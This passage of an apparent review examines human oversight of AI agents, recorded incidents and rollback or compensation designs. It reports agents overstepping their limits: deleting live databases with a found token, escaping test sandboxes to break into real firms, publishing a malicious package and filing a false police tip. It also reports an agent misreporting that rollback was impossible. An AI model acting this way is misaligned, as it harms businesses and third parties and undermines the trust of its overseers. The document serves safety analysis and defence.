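Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. This alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan probably gives users more to judge than a single command does, and users see far fewer plans than permission requests.

The wording of an agent's request for approval can make an informed decision almost impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine no matter what the script does.

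Attention may also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had longer queues and became less attentive. But they did not measure code quality directly, so some of the extra approvals may reflect better work by the agents.

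Surveys suggest that people are often least careful where the risk is highest. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still did so. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to check the agents' actions less. Those working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that autonomy, weak detection and high stakes can occur together without an attack.

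### How experienced users intervene

Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual actions and instead step in when something looks wrong. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does before it stops or the user steps in.

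*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in a survey of 115 software practitioners. About a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. Yet 76.6% paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents when necessary. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that oversight also included setting limits in advance and planning the work with the agent.

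Closely checking only some actions works only if people can recognise the dangerous ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's tasks required. Some participants could set rules in advance, but they mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. According to Salerno and colleagues, these participants' rules stopped fewer excessive actions than approving each action or using an automatic reviewer did, and people explicitly approved most of the excessive actions.

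Practice may help people oversee agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing a coding agent resolved 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, but still left nearly half unresolved.

The higher interruption rate does not measure how much harm users prevent. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching at the right moment. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a command to delete files or send an email can take effect well before the turn ends.

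## Recorded incidents and how far each one spread

At PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental firms, an agent deleted the live database in nine seconds. The company's founder and the firm that hosted the data both published accounts, so it is possible to work out what nobody could undo, who had relied on the data, what limited the harm and how much of the data was recovered. For most other incidents, at least one of these is uncertain.

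### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a test copy of the company's system when it met a mismatch in its login details. Apparently to clear the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it.

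By Saturday morning the loss had reached other businesses. People were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane's first repair was to restore the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. Customers who had signed up since then were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Elnozahy and colleagues describe the same problem with rollback, where one party returns to an earlier state and another does not. Crane expected the billing records to take weeks to sort out.

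The data turned out to be recoverable. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it had another copy. A few days later, Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that the company keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster and that PocketOS had all its data back. Crane agreed that the data had been restored, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The deletion had looked like R4 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale on Saturday, but it was R3 because recovery was possible but needed another company's help. The rental firms could not get back the Saturday they had lost, even with the data restored.

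Crane created the token to manage web addresses, and he and Abdelwahab agree in their first-hand accounts that it could do far more than that required. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious.

Press accounts add mistakes. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", but Cursor was a separate product that used Anthropic's model. Mallett also emphasises the agent's apology and its list of the rules it had broken. That list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to Crane's question, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong.

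Publicity may have helped PocketOS recover its data. Eleven days earlier, another customer had asked Railway to recover a deleted volume, in a support thread called *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the same interface was immediate and permanent. Yet Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not customers have set up their own. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A later customer, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same search in a thread called *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The two threads don't prove that Railway could have saved the other customers' data, but they do suggest that a company may call a loss permanent before anyone has looked for every copy.

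### Four other reports of lost data

In the best-known earlier case, in July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of a project that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building as a trial. danilchenko notes in *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent had said a rollback was impossible, but a rollback restored the data, and the loss stayed within Lemkin's project.

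In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands unsupervised. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the agent ran a command for comparing versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties first, and the agent gave it the live one. This reset all 22 tables, including those holding the site's users and reviews. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources, but the site still needed rebuilding. The incident affected the site's users but doesn't seem to have affected any other firm.

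Antipov's account rests on the developer's own Reddit post. The mechanism is still credible because the company that makes the database tool acknowledged the wider problem the same day. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) wrote that agents "keep wiping production databases" and announced a version with no scratch database. The case also shows that a command's name can be a poor guide to its effects, since a reviewer who saw a request to compare two structures would probably have expected it to change nothing.

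The evidence is thinner for the September 2026 incident. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim is hard to check because the developer has since removed the Reddit post that made it. The number of files is a poor measure of severity, since a single command might restore all 48,218 if the project had a complete copy elsewhere, while one unsaved document could be impossible to replace. Nothing in the claim suggests harm beyond the developer's own work.

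It is uncertain whether an agent caused the Swedish incident of October 2026. The production company Mastiff lost the final cut of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, weeks before its premiere on 22 November. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) cites a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose sources said that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server. Mia Lindqvist, programme director at the broadcaster TV4, denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed human error and a backup that did not work. Her statement does not rule out that somebody was using an AI tool at the time.

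The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again. Whatever caused the deletion, it also harmed a second company, TV4, which had to postpone the season until the following year.

| Case | What disappeared | Harm beyond the owner | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A trial project's live database | None known | The data, through a rollback |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live data and the backups stored with it | Rental firms and their customers | All the data, from off-site backups |
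| Personal website, July 2026 | The contents of 22 tables | The site's users | Most of the information |
| Project files, September 2026 | 48,218 files, by the developer's account | None known | Not established |
| Swedish television, October 2026 | The final cut of a season | The broadcaster | Only the raw footage, which was never lost |

In the incidents where the outcome is known, how much the owner recovered depended mainly on whether a usable copy existed somewhere the deletion did not reach. The agent's speed made little difference. PocketOS lost its data in seconds and recovered all of it, while the website was deleted over about ten minutes and only partly restored.

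Deletions also tend to spread differently from false records. When data are missing, the systems that need them usually stop working, and somebody notices within hours. The rental firms could not hand over cars to customers they could not identify, but they also did not give cars to the wrong people. When a record is false, as at the invented retailer, the systems that use it keep running.

### Incidents that crossed into other organisations

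On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

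The case that spread furthest involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Anthropic analysed the case in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One company's scanner leaked its login details during the check, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

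PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package within about an hour, which stopped new installations but could not undo the leak of login details or the access to the database. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session reached a time limit that had nothing to do with the harm. Fortunately, the package reached companies that expect some packages to be malicious, though one of them was still vulnerable.

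People took much longer to detect the incidents. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July. It found the three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its first report had not noticed anything.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its test, and did so in four separate runs. The July report describes stolen login details and access to several hundred rows of live data. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The harm reached another organisation in a single step, with the agent acting directly on the company's systems and no other system passing the error along.

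Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. First-hand accounts are still the best evidence available, but early ones can be incomplete or mistaken, even when the author has the full record of the agent's actions.

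A much smaller incident nearly spread in a different way. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms, according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description.

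An AI model submitted a false tip on an unsolved Philadelphia Police homicide case, but a spam filter caught it before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The action was irreversible because the model could not recall the message, but it had almost no reach. Nobody acted on the tip, so there was little to repair. The filter served as an independent check, but it looks for junk messages and not for false evidence, so a more detailed tip might have passed.

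Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with unintended actions that had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Both reactions are reasonable. The harm was small, but if the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed.

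### Three failures of ordinary automation

Official reports on conventional software failures trace how the failures spread in more detail than most accounts of agents do. In its 2013 order against Knight Capital, an American trading firm, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, old code on that server began sending orders to the stock market without tracking which ones the market had already filled. While processing 212 customer orders, the firm made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

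Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the old code to run on those as well. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The trades were irreversible for practical purposes because other firms had bought and sold the shares in good faith. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

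The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was mainly a common-cause failure, meaning that the computers crashed from the same fault and did not cause one another to crash. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty file to its software on Windows computers around the world. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file relied on 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, so each computer crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that the file affected about 8.5 million machines.

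CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but staff had to repair many of the others by hand. Failures then cascaded through the organisations that depended on those machines. Delta Air Lines, for example, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the clearest cascade of the three. According to Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), it started with two copies of a program that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One copy, which was running late, checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but before it applied that list, the other copy applied an even newer one. The late copy then replaced the newer list with its own. The other copy, which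 was deleting old lists, deleted that one too, and DynamoDB was left with no addresses.

This is essentially Khan's stale generation, but without a language model. What followed was a chain of separate failures:

1. Programs could not find DynamoDB, including the AWS system that keeps track of its physical servers.
2. That system lost its record of which servers were available, so customers could not start new virtual machines.
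3. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the system then tried to re-register so many servers at once that the attempts expired before they finished.
4. When virtual machines did start, their network settings arrived late. Health checks took them for faulty machines and removed working capacity.

Most services recovered at about 2:20 p.m., nearly 12 hours after engineers had repaired the first fault. The repair didn't stop the cascade because other faults were by then keeping it going.

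Each of these failures disrupted more organisations or cost more money than any agent incident described above. Automation can therefore produce severe cascades without agents, and a cascade that involves an agent is not necessarily a new kind of event. The failures also differed in how reversible they were. Knight could not reverse its trades, but CrowdStrike's and Amazon's customers eventually got working systems back and lost mainly time.

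Amazon could reconstruct its failure step by step because its engineers had built all the connected systems and had records of each. Someone investigating a failure among linked agents at several companies would rarely have that advantage.

### How many of the agent incidents were cascades

Three of the seven main agent incidents (Replit, the personal website and the 48,218 files) were deletions with no known effect on other organisations. In two more, at PocketOS and Mastiff, a single loss disrupted a business that relied on the missing material. The false tip stopped at the first system it reached. Only the malicious package passed through several systems, from the repository to a scanner and then to a company's database.

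PocketOS fits the basic definition of a cascade, because the database failure caused the rental firms' work to fail, and the restored database then did not match the billing system. It fits OWASP's wording, "chained autonomous actions", less well, because the rental firms' difficulties came from missing information rather than further actions by software.

In the seven cases, no agent's mistake led a second agent to make another. Even the malicious package only partly fits that pattern. The scanners installed it automatically, as a triggered automation would, but the model that had uploaded it also carried out the last step. Anthropic found that each of its incidents involved a single copy of Claude working alone.

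The direct evidence for cascades between agents therefore comes from the experiments and models discussed earlier. The incidents support parts of the argument, namely that agents take destructive actions nobody requested, that their credentials often allow more than the task needs, and that harm can reach other organisations within a day. None of the incidents has yet combined all three in a long chain of agents.

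### How Cyera arrived at 188 cases

The most prominent count of such incidents is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera. The researchers started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and kept 344 as verified and relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, they found that an AI system had harmed a company's live systems with no attacker involved. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. They did not publish an error rate for either step.

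The categories do not add up to the headline figure. The article lists 59 cases of poor access control, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, which makes 218. Some cases may belong to two categories, but the article does not explain this. Its chart and text also disagree about how the 137 divide:

| Type of damage | In the text | In the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and code destruction | 65 | 69 |
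| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

Several of the examples don't clearly fit the definition. One involves a person's Windows computer, not a company's live system. In another, an agent moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between two of the same user's accounts, which sounds easy to reverse. The exposure of customer records at Sears Home Services was serious, but an agent did not necessarily cause it. The database was publicly accessible, and the article attributes such exposures to badly configured storage or access controls.

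Duplicates may also have inflated the total. In a longer version, Halamish and Tokarev list three separate incidents in which agents stuck in a loop each ran up a bill of $47,000. The matching amounts could be a coincidence, or the three incidents could be versions of one widely repeated story.

The same version reports that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, but Crane and Railway both contradict this. The mistake probably came from early coverage. An entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has a summary labelled as AI-generated that lists "significant data loss", but the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records that Railway helped recover the data. Cyera drew on both collections, so a researcher who combined them would have found two different outcomes for the same event.

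The error matters because Halamish and Tokarev argue that the damage is "usually irreversible, since the agent acts at machine speed". Speed can prevent a person from stopping an action, but it does not determine whether anyone can reverse it. Their opening example, PocketOS, shows the difference.

Their explanation of the trend is also uncertain. They found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to agents gaining more freedom to act. But more people were also using coding agents by then, and journalists and developers may have become more likely to report failures. Without data on how many agents were in use or how many tasks they carried out, it is impossible to tell from the count whether the risk per task rose or agents were carrying out more tasks.

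Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject, as it published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) in a series that accompanied the launch of a product called Agent Guardian. This does not make the count wrong, and Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that dramatic public incidents are over-represented. The count is reasonable evidence that agents have damaged live systems many times, but poor evidence of how often they do so. It provides almost no information about cascades because the researchers sorted cases by the type of damage and not by how far each one spread.

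### Which incidents go unrecorded

A false record that leads to a few unnecessary refunds is much less likely to become public than a missing database, which is obvious to its owner and makes a good story. The people affected by the false record may never learn that an agent was involved. The invented retailer's customers would see a refund and an email, the supplier would see an ordinary order, and each company would hold only part of the evidence.

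Differences in reporting rates can change which kind of incident appears more common. Suppose that one in five deletions becomes public but only one in 50 quiet errors does. A collection with 90 deletions and 10 quiet errors would then represent 450 deletions and 500 quiet errors. These rates are invented. Because nobody knows the real ones, we cannot conclude from the small number of recorded cascades that cascades are rare.

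Anthropic did not notice its incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, although it had transcripts of every step. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a break-in from January 2026. A second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A company with only ordinary logs and no particular reason to look would probably find less.

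Timing distorts the record in the opposite direction, because people tend to write about a loss while it is still happening, before anyone knows how much they will recover. Much of the later coverage relied on Crane's post, which was written before the recovery, and the corrections reached fewer places. Incident databases may therefore overstate how often deletions are permanent, while missing many of the less noticeable errors that spread.

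The wish to avoid blame can also distort accounts of an incident. A company may prefer to say that an AI system acted alone, because that sounds less careless than a failed backup, while a supplier of AI tools has reason to emphasise how its customer set them up. The Swedish case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to settle such a dispute. A log showing each command on Mastiff's server and the account that sent it would be more useful than either side's description.

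## Delaying, undoing and compensating for agents' actions

PocketOS recovered its data because Railway kept a copy that the agent's command could not reach. Engineers can also plan for recovery by holding an agent's action until someone has checked it, or by preparing a second action that offsets the first. Few designs for long-running agents include such plans. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27 (6%) offered any way to roll back a change. Fewer still could roll back effects outside the agent's own records. The survey also covers benchmarks and background theory, which have no reason to include a rollback, so the 6% is not a share of products in use.

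### Sagas

Database engineers developed the main alternative to rollback for transactions that last hours or days. A database usually locks the records a transaction uses until the transaction commits, so a long transaction keeps other users waiting. It is also more likely to end in deadlock, where transactions wait for each other's records and none can continue. In one analysis by Gray, the frequency of deadlock grows with the fourth power of the number of records a transaction uses, so doubling that number makes deadlock 16 times as frequent.

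Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ. Each commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes, and each has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Either every step of a saga succeeds, or the saga stops partway and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. The final step needs no compensation because no later step can fail. Putting the action that is hardest to undo last therefore makes sense, although this protects only one such action per saga.

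Restoring an old value can erase other people's later changes, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's file test. A compensating step that cancels an airline reservation therefore subtracts one from the current number of reservations instead of restoring the earlier count.

Because a saga releases locks early, other programs can act on its results before it fails. Cascading rollback would undo those programs' work too. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain that compensation deliberately leaves that work in place. It guarantees a consistent state, but not necessarily the state that would have existed without the original transaction. In their example, a customer returns goods to a shop after the sale has triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to cancel the order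 and whether to take the customer off the list.

### Compensating for the returns agent's mistake

The invented retailer could run its response to a defective batch as a saga with four steps.

| Step | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: mark the batch as defective | C₁: correct the record | Decisions that other agents have based on it |
| T₂: refund the customers | C₂: ask for the money back | Refunds that customers do not return |
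| T₃: order replacement stock | C₃: cancel the order | The cancellation fee, and the cost of any lorry already booked |
| T₄: email the customers | C₄: send a correction | Harm to customers who acted on the first email, and any disclosure of personal data |

If the email service fails after the first three steps, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, and no customer receives a false notice. With the returns agent's mistake, however, all four steps succeed and the saga ends normally. Korth and colleagues describe such a transaction as "committed erroneously", meaning that the system found nothing wrong with it and the reason to reverse it came later from outside the system. Someone at the retailer has to notice the mistake and start the compensations, which must now include C₄ because the emails have been sent.

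Compensations can fail too. A payment company might reject C₂ because a customer's card has expired. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing a second version of each compensation for the system to try, or having a programmer fix the fault by hand, which they admit is inelegant but practical. The saga holds no locks during the repair, so other database users can keep working, as can the supplier's agent, which may book the lorry before anyone has repaired C₃.

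### Compensation for agents that choose their own steps

Sagas are designed for steps that a programmer knows in advance, but an agent chooses each step as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its steps but leaves recovery to separate software. RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log, calling the tool that reverses each completed action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Developers can specify these pairs, or RAC can use a language model to find them.

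In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed. The correct response was to cancel the first two. The researchers ran each system three times with each of two models.

| System | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
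| SagaLLM, which plans the whole task first | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it. Still, the more capable model, GPT-5.4, did not solve this problem. It helped with another problem, in which a machine broke down permanently. The ordinary agent failed all three runs of that problem with Gemini and passed all three with GPT-5.4.

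A system can also compensate far more than it needs to. When the researchers removed the limits on SagaLLM in the broken-machine task, it kept replanning and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a live system, each would have been a side effect, such as a cancellation or a reversed payment.

A more serious weakness is that RAC treats an action as having no side effects if it can't find a tool that reverses it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless actions have no opposite (there is no "unprint" command), and raising an error each time would disrupt normal work. But sending an email has no opposite either. RAC would therefore handle some R4 actions on Waghmare and Sufi's scale as if they were R0, and its rollback would skip the effects that most need attention. Perera and colleagues suggest letting users decide what happens in such cases.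 When RAC can't work around a failure, it also undoes every logged action, including any that the failure did not affect.

### Holding effects until the whole task is checked

No later action can effectively compensate for a disclosure, so it has to be prevented. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's effects in staging until the system has checked the whole task.

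Cordon sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy. Only the agent sees the changed version, and it can continue working. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, Cordon puts the request in a queue called an effect outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce each change and message. At the end, Cordon checks all of this together, then either applies the changes and sends the queued requests or discards both.

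Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. Suppose an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the engineers on call. Each step looks routine, and the summary may not contain the key in its original form, so a filter that searches for keys could miss it. Cordon's record connects the message to the logs, and its rules can block the message because of that connection.

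Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences adapted from existing methods stopped 14 in time, missed 26 and detected five only after the harm was done. Cordon stopped all 45.

The perfect score partly reflects how the test was built. The researchers created the workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, all of which Cordon's rules could recognise. In one workflow, Cordon stopped a clean-up command that deleted many files inside a folder the agent was allowed to change, because the number of files exceeded a preset limit. A harmful deletion below the limit would need a different rule. The score of 14 is a total across nine kinds of defence, each tested on five workflows, so it does not show what a company could achieve by using several of them together.

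Cordon did not noticeably reduce the agent's success at ordinary work. On a subset of one standard benchmark, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of another, it completed 100% either way. In the 45 risky workflows, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a simulated user approved everything, and fell to 23.6 seconds when the user rejected risky actions, because the agent stopped sooner. The runs in which the user approved everything involved 45 approval requests. Asking a person for approval prevents harm only if the person rejects dangerous actions, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

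Using its shadow copy, Cordon removed every trace of an agent's mistake in all 15 trials, and the agent could continue each time. The ordinary restore command in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences because Git does not track every file. A more thorough Git clean-up removed these differences but still failed in three trials because it did not restore file permissions.

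Once Cordon releases a message, it can only record what happened and support compensation. If a crash occurs during release, it may be unclear whether the message was sent. Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, which avoids paying a refund twice but may mean that a customer is never paid. Cordon also cannot stage effects it cannot detect, such as changes that a plug-in makes internally and does not report.

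At the retailer, Cordon could hold the refunds, order and emails together and show that they all depend on a single inspection, which would help a reviewer. But Cordon's check covers only one task, and the retailer's agents treat their jobs as separate tasks. If the returns agent finishes first, its false record leaves the shadow copy, and the other three agents start work assuming it is true.

### Waiting for shared notes to settle

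Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, deal with records that pass between agents. They start from the principle that "a memory write is not a belief commit". An agent can save a note for other agents, but MemTX treats it as tentative until it passes four checks:

1. The agent is confident enough in the note, or the source is authoritative enough.
2. The note is still within the period for which it is valid.
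3. It does not conflict with a newer or more authoritative note, or copy private information into a shared one.
4. It does not depend on a note that someone is withdrawing.

Suppose a customer service agent notes that order 841 qualifies for a refund. The refund tool is on a list of irreversible tools, so MemTX blocks it until the agent commits or abandons the note. If developers have marked the transaction as affecting the outside world, MemTX also requires at least one note that it has promoted to a final "action-safe" state before it allows the call.

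If someone later withdraws the note, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes beliefs that depended on the note and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It logs that compensation is due for any reversible tool action, and logs a "leaked" effect for any irreversible one, such as a refund already paid. Someone can use the log to find where to look, but MemTX does not perform the compensation or recover the money.

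The researchers built 90 test cases from six kinds of failure, including false tool results, outdated notes that arrive late, and conflicting notes. Each kind had ten traps and five controls. In the controls, the agent had to complete a legitimate task, so a system that blocked everything would do badly. A second set of 56 cases combined several failures. The researchers compared MemTX with eight other methods, including their own versions of Cordon and of Khan's program.

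| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Best other method | MemTX, 56 harder cases | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

MemTX did best in every comparison except on the original cases with GPT-5.5, where the difference was too small to be meaningful. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the five models but had the lowest MemTX score on those cases, so a better model does not necessarily make better use of the system. In a separate test of 24 refund decisions, MemTX led to no wrong irreversible actions with any model, while the other methods led to them in 12.5% to 50% of decisions.

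These results favour MemTX partly by design. Li and colleagues wrote each family of harder cases to require one part of MemTX, so a method without that part was bound to fail there.

They also removed parts of MemTX one at a time. Success on the 90 cases fell by about 11 percentage points without the check for conflicting notes, the privacy rule or the repair of derived notes. Removing the block on irreversible actions made no difference to those cases. In the harder set, MemTX without the block failed every case in which an agent acts after an outdated note, but there were only four of them. The refund test provides better evidence for the block. When the researchers added it to Khan's method, the rate of wrong irreversible actions fell from 50% to 25% with four of the five models, and from 29% to 12.5% with the fifth.

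Two groups of the harder cases exposed gaps in the methods. In one group, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method failed all of these cases with every model. GPT-5.5, for instance, copied the text without declaring its source, so MemTX had no link to check. Unrecorded links also limit MemTX's ability to repair derived notes.

In the other group, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated note, but the agent tried again. The second attempt started after the newer note had arrived, so MemTX no longer flagged it as late. With three of the five models, such retries defeated every method's protection against outdated notes.

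The researchers also acknowledge that MemTX marks each tool as permanently reversible or irreversible, so it cannot represent a refund that someone can cancel until it settles. They further acknowledge that most test runs with language models used only the weaker version of the block. The stricter version made little difference for most models when the store already contained action-safe notes, but any such note satisfies the rule, even one unrelated to the action.

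The weaker version has the opposite problem, since an unrelated tentative note can block an action. In tests with at most three agents per case, MemTX allowed at least 93% of legitimate actions, but that share might fall with more agents. Suppose each agent writes a note at random about every ten minutes, and each note takes a minute to settle. With five agents, an average of 0.5 notes are pending, and the chance that none is pending is e^(−0.5), or 61%. With 20 agents, the average is two and the chance falls to 14%. Most irreversible actions would then have to wait, even if the notes had nothing to do with them.

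### When a check blocks a safe action

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often checks for outdated information block safe actions. In one of their examples, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to put it into use, but the record changes before the agent acts. The action is still safe if the change is a new entry in an audit field, but not if the snapshot has since failed validation.

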